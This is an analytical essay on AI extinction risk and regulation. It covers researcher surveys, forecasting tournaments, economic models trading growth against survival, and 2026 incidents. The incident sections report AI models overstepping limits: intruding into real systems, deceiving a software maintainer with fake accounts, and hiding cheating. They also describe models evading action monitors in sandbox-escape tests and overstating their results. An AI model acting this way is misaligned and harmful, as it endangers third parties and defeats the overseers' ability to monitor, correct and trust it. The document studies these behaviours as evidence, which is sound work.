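| Whistleblower protection | Staff who think a model is too dangerous to build or release | Staff and contractors who report the mistreatment of users or workers |

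A law can therefore use wording that both sides accept and still satisfy only one of them. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, so it doesn't require a company to report that its model rejected qualified job applicants because of their race. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against laws aimed at catastrophe doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Lawmakers could cover both kinds of harm in one law or several.

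The agreement ends when an audit finds something alarming. Amodei and the sponsors of the three bills in Congress want the government to be able to block the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of giving officials standing authority over releases, and would rather use the warning to fix the systems the model could attack. That works for a software flaw that engineers can patch in a few weeks, but an audit might also find that a model is deceiving its developers, which fixing other systems would not solve.

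## How likely extinction is: expert forecasts and observed AI behaviour

Experts differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Andrew Ng puts the chance at one in 10 million, while some researchers who have worked at the leading companies put it at 50% or more. An audit that caught a model deceiving its developers would therefore alarm some experts much more than others. The available evidence consists of experts' guesses and the behaviour of today's models.

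### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues took part in the latest survey, from 2024. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was therefore at least 10%.

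That apparent doubling since the 2023 survey may come from the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts put three versions to different random groups. The version about "future AI advances causing" this outcome drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%, but the version about a human inability to control AI causing the same outcome had a median of 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. If the "over half" from 2024 comes from the question about control, researchers' views may hardly have changed.

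The 2023 medians are also inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a change of wording doubled the median. Wording affected dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

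The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, almost exactly as in the real sample, yet only two of them would have put the chance at 5%. The real answers were about as scattered, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That study also put the question to 241 AI models, but their answer of 10% adds little evidence because the models were trained on what people had written on the subject.

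Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers that AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" and not extinction, many respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not skew the figure, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

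Of the 15% of contacted researchers who replied to the survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, that is still about 6% of all the researchers contacted, so the survey can't be used to claim that the whole field is unconcerned.

Researchers can expect AI to do more good than harm, worry most about misinformation, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. The results of a University College London (UCL) survey are therefore compatible with such forecasts, though they seem very different. Tech Brew (2025) reported that, of the 4,260 AI researchers UCL surveyed in the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw the reverse. The UCL team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*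 that extinction was not what troubled most researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. UCL's response rate was 4%, lower than that of the AI Impacts survey.

How people come to take part in a survey can affect the results more than any of this. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question much like the one from AI Impacts before the discussion began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the AI Impacts result partly to who chose to attend.

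### Forecasters who argued with one another

Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups spent months explaining their estimates and trying to persuade one another. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

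The experts' 3% estimate is lower than the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, but it covers only extinction, and only by a set date. More surprisingly, the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight after months of argument.

To find out why, the institute then had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, debate for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe included the collapse of civilisation without recovery as well as extinction.

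The two sides understood each other's arguments fairly well and mostly agreed about what AI would do before 2030, but they disagreed about the decades after that. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive more slowly and thought people would have time to respond. Because humanity has survived everything so far, they also wanted strong evidence before assigning a high probability to an unprecedented event like extinction. The worried group thought that building something smarter than people was already a good reason to expect trouble, so the burden of proof should lie with anyone who called it safe.

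When the researchers extended the period to 1,000 years and included severe harm short of extinction, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%. So part of the dispute is about how soon AI would do serious damage. Forecasts of AI progress are therefore relevant, and both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated that progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Across all the questions the institute could check by then, neither group was clearly more accurate.

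By 2026 superforecasters expected AI to improve slightly faster than experts did. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. For AI that can finish eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median dates were 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. METR, which runs that test, added Anthropic's powerful Mythos model only near the end of the survey, so many panelists probably answered without seeing its result.

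If capable AI arrives by these dates, it could cause extinction at any point in the roughly half a century left before 2100, which weakens one of the sceptics' reasons for a low estimate. But a sceptic who expects capable AI in 2047 may still think extinction unlikely because they expect people to control it.

### What the percentages can bear

People often struggle to express very small chances. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When it asked for odds instead and listed the odds of some rare events for comparison, the median was about one in 30 million. AI researchers are better with numbers, but some may also write 5% when they mean "small, but I can't rule it out". This can't account for all of the concern, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and still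 gave about one in 260.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics object to asking researchers about extinction at all, because they think framing a survey around it helps to promote the idea. This is a fair warning about headlines, but without such questions nobody would know how many researchers are worried.

Figures from individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including those of Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Set beside the survey results, they refer to different events over different periods:

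| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | 1 in 10 million | Extinction within a century |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction, with no deadline given |
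| Marcus Williams | 70% | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams' figure is the most alarming in the table, but someone who expects regulation could agree with it and still think extinction unlikely.

The word "catastrophe" causes similar confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples of such outcomes were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cost that much, so we can infer almost nothing about extinction from this result. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.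 We can infer almost nothing about extinction from that survey either, because a researcher could favour this whether they put the risk at 50% or 1%.

Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so past forecasts can't show whom to trust about them. Another decade of survival wouldn't refute Hubinger either, because survival is likely even if the chance of disaster is 10%. Forecasters do have a record on AI progress, and many have underestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI. That is a reason to distrust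 sceptics whose case depends on slow progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems will be dangerous.

More knowledge might bring experts closer together, but it isn't clear in which direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

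For these reasons, the surveys can't support a calculation that depends on whether the risk is 2% or 8%. They do show that some people who understand AI take the danger seriously, but they don't establish how large a risk would justify a costly rule.

### Models that broke into real systems

By 9 September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment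 in these four cases.

The extinction argument depends on a system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Claude did not conceal what it did, and its behaviour was closer to carelessness. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence for the argument, since they tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

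A separate test in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, produced more disturbing behaviour. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model deceived the maintainer, though this isn't the same as secretly working against its own developers.

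The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

The replays make it harder to argue that the model treated the whole exercise as a game. That explanation is still possible, because a model might treat the target as fictional even when a tester says it is real. The gap between the model's statements and its actions also weakens the hope that teaching a model right from wrong will be enough to make it behave well.

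Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, which should reassure people who think developers can fix such faults as they find them. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better behaved or because they were better at recognising a test, and the number of attacks alone doesn't show which.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an alignment nonprofit, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and thinks such a loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". Sceptics again point out that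 safeguards were missing and the damage was small, and add that the testers had asked for hacking. Both readings fit the facts, and Veiga found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Whether people can still see what models are doing

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, so developers can read a bad plan before the model carries it out. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this advantage is shrinking because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

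The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely, while another system monitored them. Recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. A sceptic can point out that the models were following instructions, so the experiment tested what they could do and not what they would choose to do. Someone more worried would reply that a badly trained model could use the same ability without being asked, and that developers would have trouble noticing.

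The trend may be hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, making models better would also make their reasoning less visible. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

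Some gaps in monitoring have simpler causes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI did no monitoring during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models. This supports the optimists' claim that companies can learn from their mistakes, though OpenAI needed outsiders with unusually deep access to find this one.

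Worse monitoring makes reassuring findings less informative, though it doesn't in itself make a model more dangerous. If developers see no scheming in a model whose reasoning they can read, that is fairly strong evidence that it isn't scheming, but the evidence is weaker if the model can do much of its reasoning where they can't read it.

### Whether AI can improve itself

Much of the case for urgency depends on recursive self-improvement, and AI researchers are divided about it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was 50%. But respondents did not expect a sudden jump in ability. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

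Since then, AI has become much better at the work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers confidently say AI won't be able to do soon. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a better way to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that Epoch gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find a method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

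METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. This can be true even though AI fails this badly at inventing methods, if it speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't help with the decisions, the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. A runaway loop would require AI to take over the decisions as well, and Epoch's test suggests that the models it tested could not do that.

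This is fairly good evidence that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived by October, but weaker evidence about next year. A company could run thousands of attempts at once and use a computer to measure whether each new training method works, so AI might find good methods by trial and error. Because the newer models Epoch tested already had the answer, their better results don't show how much more inventive they had become.

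The models in Epoch's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. Many plans for making superintelligence safe would have AI do much of the safety research, because people couldn't keep up. If AI exaggerates its success at improving training, it might also exaggerate its success at making itself safe. Claims about safety would be harder to check, because researchers have no agreed score for it as they do for training improvements.

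### Why the evidence hasn't brought the two sides together

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, reasonable people can watch the same events and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic and a worried forecaster both think the incidents of 2026 were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by three. A sceptic who started at 0.12%, like the median sceptic in the 2023 debate, would move to 0.36%, while a forecaster who started at 20% would move to 43%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap would have grown from about 20 percentage points to more than 40.

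To raise that sceptic's estimate to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The incidents are far weaker evidence than that, because AI that is careless but controllable would probably also have broken into outside systems if people had told it to hack, left it connected to the internet and switched off its safeguards.

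The participants in the 2023 debate looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. The intrusions of 2026 are relevant to this question because models reached systems far outside their tests, though OpenAI and Anthropic could still stop them.

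## How to weigh a chance of extinction against growth

Two people could agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about regulating it. One might accept that chance in exchange for a much richer world, while the other would refuse it no matter how rich the world became. Lawyers have mostly discussed such choices through the precautionary principle, and economists have built models in which a society trades growth against survival.

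### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that when damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of danger before passing any law, but it is little help in choosing a law, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

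The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. A group of scientists, officials and activists endorsed it in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. For AI, it would require a company to show that its next model was safe, and any remaining doubt would count against the company. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible harm.

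The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. If a government stops a new AI model, for example, patients may die of a disease that the model would have helped to cure. Nobody can prove that they won't, so the principle, read literally, forbids the ban as well as the model.

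Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. A loss hurts more than a missed gain of the same size, vivid dangers come to mind easily, and the side effects of a rule are hard to see. With AI, these habits could lead people to exaggerate the danger, because films have made robot uprisings vivid, or to underestimate it, because nobody remembers a human extinction.

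*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong form as a rule about who has to supply the evidence. On this reading, the principle requires companies to research the risks of their products. That largely avoids the paralysis critics warn of, since a legislature can put the burden of proof on drug makers or AI developers without putting it on everyone else. The legislature still has to decide how much proof is enough.

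Sunstein later proposed narrower principles. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a huge disaster, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and help only much later. Sometimes nobody can put a probability on the disaster. A companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), adds that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay for an option to prevent it later. A government might pay now for evaluators and for the ability to shut down a data centre quickly, even if it doesn't want to stop anyone yet.

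These versions suit extinction much better than the strong form does. But opponents of regulation have a worst case too, such as a dictatorship getting superintelligence first. And hardly anyone would give up much growth to avoid a risk of one in 10 million. So even someone who accepts Sunstein's principle needs to know how large a sacrifice a given risk justifies.

### A one-step gamble

Suppose a society can use AI once. With probability p, everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone's consumption rises permanently to G times today's level.

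Economists compare these outcomes with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to how good life is at each level of consumption. In this example, extinction has a value of 0, today's consumption is 1, and life today is worth 6 units, so u(1) = 6. If p is the chance of extinction and G is consumption after growth, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × u(G) is greater than u(1). The highest acceptable p is therefore 1 − u(1)/u(G).

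The 6 comes from the value Americans seem to put on their own survival. Economists infer this value from people's choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. A typical estimate is about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

Two common utility functions agree about life today and disagree about wealth. The first is logarithmic, u = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption. The second is u = 7 − 1/c. All the resulting percentages are illustrative:

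| Consumption multiplied by | Highest acceptable risk with 6 + ln(c) | Highest acceptable risk with 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| 1 million | 70% | 14% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, however rich people already are, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk. With the second function, each doubling halves the remaining distance to a limit of 7. Life is worth 6 units today, 6.5 after one doubling and 6.75 after two. AI can therefore never add more than one unit to today's six, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above one in seven, or about 14%.

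The two functions can also lead to opposite conclusions about a safety law. Suppose unregulated AI would make people four times as rich with a 10% risk of extinction, while with the law they would be only twice as rich but the risk would fall to 5%. With logarithmic utility, the expected value is 6.65 without the law and 6.36 with it, so the law is a mistake. With the other function, the values are 6.08 and 6.18, so the law is worth having. People using either function would want to build AI, and they accept the same probabilities and effects of the law. They disagree only about how much people gain from being four times as rich instead of twice as rich.

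Evidence can't easily settle that. Economists can study how people trade money against danger at ordinary incomes, but no society has ever had an average income 100 times that of the United States today. The second function also makes the strong assumption that people today already enjoy six-sevenths of all the wellbeing that wealth could ever bring. Someone who expects AI to create good things that no money can buy now would reject that assumption.

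### Growth, and longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones developed this kind of reasoning in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In the simpler of his two models, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the tradeoff.

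People value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, so a 1% annual risk of extinction is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. AI raises their consumption by 10% a year, so they keep using it. As they get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If utility is instead 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of its starting level, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

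If the annual risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so an average American should refuse to start, whichever utility function applies. With 7 − 1/c, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would still gain, because they value a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and the 2% risk is then as bad as losing 5% of it. People who agree about the probability and the utility function can therefore still disagree about whether to start because one of them is poorer. They can't each act on their own view, because extinction would affect everyone.

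In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept for three kinds of benefit. The first column measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At values close to 1, utility is almost logarithmic in consumption, and at 2 it is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption.

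| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, and life expectancy of 200 | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the one-in-seven risk in the one-step example. The risk is lower because people in this model would also get richer without AI, so they give up less by refusing it.

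Longer life justifies accepting far more extinction risk than greater wealth does. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary death are "in the same units" because both are ways of dying, whereas extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. The size of the effect depends on his assumptions. If future years are discounted at 1% and the death rate is 1%, a life is worth about 50 of today's years. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67. A 25% chance of losing 67 years leaves 50 on average, so longer life justifies a risk of about 25% even without any gain in wealth.

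This is the best economic argument for accepting a large risk, and a more careful version of Marc Andreessen's point about deaths from delay. But it depends on AI doubling life expectancy, which would be an enormous medical advance. It also compares using AI now with never using it, whereas a ten-year delay would lose only the lives that AI could have saved in that decade.

### How much to spend on safety

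Jones later asked how much people should spend to make AI safer if they are going to build it anyway. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the $10 million that US government agencies typically use as the value of saving one life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. This figure doesn't depend on any concern for future generations.

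For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't think that amount was necessarily right, but the response shows that a society will make a large sacrifice to avoid a risk of this size.

The full model requires assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and total spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million runs with varying assumptions, the optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs, the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

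The 15.8% figure seems inconsistent with the paper's inputs. Ten years of spending at that rate costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten. If it counted all ten, 15.8% would be the right answer for a risk of about 10%. At a risk of 1%, society should spend nothing on safety measures as weak as these. The averages across the 10 million runs are too high for the same reason.

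The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this part of the model. A programme that cost 1% of GDP for ten years and removed half of a 1% risk would cost about $8,500 per person and be worth about $50,000 per person. So the case for spending depends heavily on whether safety research works, and nobody has measured that.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. In both papers, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables suggest. In the spending model, counting as many future people as are alive today raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

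Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. If AI only makes people richer, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero, because more is at stake. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones discounts the future less. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

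The reason is that all later generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, Jones supposes that the same number of people are born each year and that AI doubles their lifespans. The population eventually doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that.

Many people will find this hard to accept, and they can reject it and still care about future generations. They might think that doubling the population isn't worth risking the lives of people who already exist. A person born in 2200 would get the longer life whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, so concern for the distant future is a reason to develop AI at some point but a poor reason to hurry.

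### Adopting slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology. In its model, a new technology can spread through every sector and improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have harmful uses that cause a disaster. If that happens, some sectors already using it can't switch back.

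Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to move into the others as confidence grows. In the numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

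In this example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

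Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits the misuse of AI in business much better than extinction. A disaster in the model costs a sector between one and five times its output, and people survive and can change course. Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety if a badly trained AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take over. In the model, society learns just as much whether or not it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few places might teach people more, which would be a reason to start some uses sooner.

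Their case for regulation is stronger than their case for a particular timetable. Companies pay for only part of the harm they cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly. The government could correct this with a tax that varied by sector. If it couldn't design one, it could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked lower.

A tax on harm also works less well when people disagree about the risk. The company pays for damage it does to others, but it decides what to release using its own estimate of the danger. A developer who thinks disaster is impossible expects to pay nothing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxes fall short for this reason, since regulators can't observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator decide whether to release a system at once or test it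 in a restricted setting first, then release or withdraw it based on the results. This is close to what the sponsors of the bills in Congress want, but it works only if the test itself is safe.

### What a delay would have to achieve

Jones says that his 2023 models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. A rough calculation with his assumptions shows that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points. At a 1% discount rate and a 1% death rate, the whole future is worth about 50 times as much as one year. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, very advanced AI would make each year worth nearly 7 units instead of 6. The future with AI is then worth about 350 units, and a year's delay loses about one of them.

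With logarithmic utility and 100 times the consumption, the future is worth about 530 units of utility, and delaying AI by a year loses 4.6 of them. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.9 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, this threshold rises to about 1.2 points and the other threshold rises to about 0.7.

People whose largest acceptable risks are as far apart as 14% and 43% may therefore still agree on a short delay. If a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, both should want to wait. Someone who thinks the whole risk is 0.1% shouldn't, because there is too little risk to remove. A small change also altered the results of *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post that adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in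 the code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases after all.

Waiting doesn't always reduce the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates two kinds of danger. One builds up with every month that a dangerous model exists, and the other comes with each step to a stronger model. Going slowly means living longer with each model, so it helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset the longer exposure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who found that faster technological development can lower the total risk if a society that stands still remains exposed to other dangers.

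Gan's model of delay covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not an estimate. The model's regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up.

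Without safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take about three months, so they would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, they would need more than 30 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its two promises.

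One policy that can keep both promises is to work only on safety at first and then develop AI at the normal pace. The supply of computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. In Gan's scenario, a version of this policy lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. This result depends more on the productivity of safety research than on anything a regulator controls, and the regulator has to write the rule before anyone knows how productive that research will be.

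### Whether a rule would lower the risk

The calculations so far treat society as a single decision-maker. In reality, several companies are racing, and each gets most of the reward for going faster while sharing the danger with everyone else. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of this competition, using the same 18 months and 75% risk for three competing companies. If one rule set the speed for all three to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. That rule doesn't account for harm to people outside the companies, so the best speed for society might be different.

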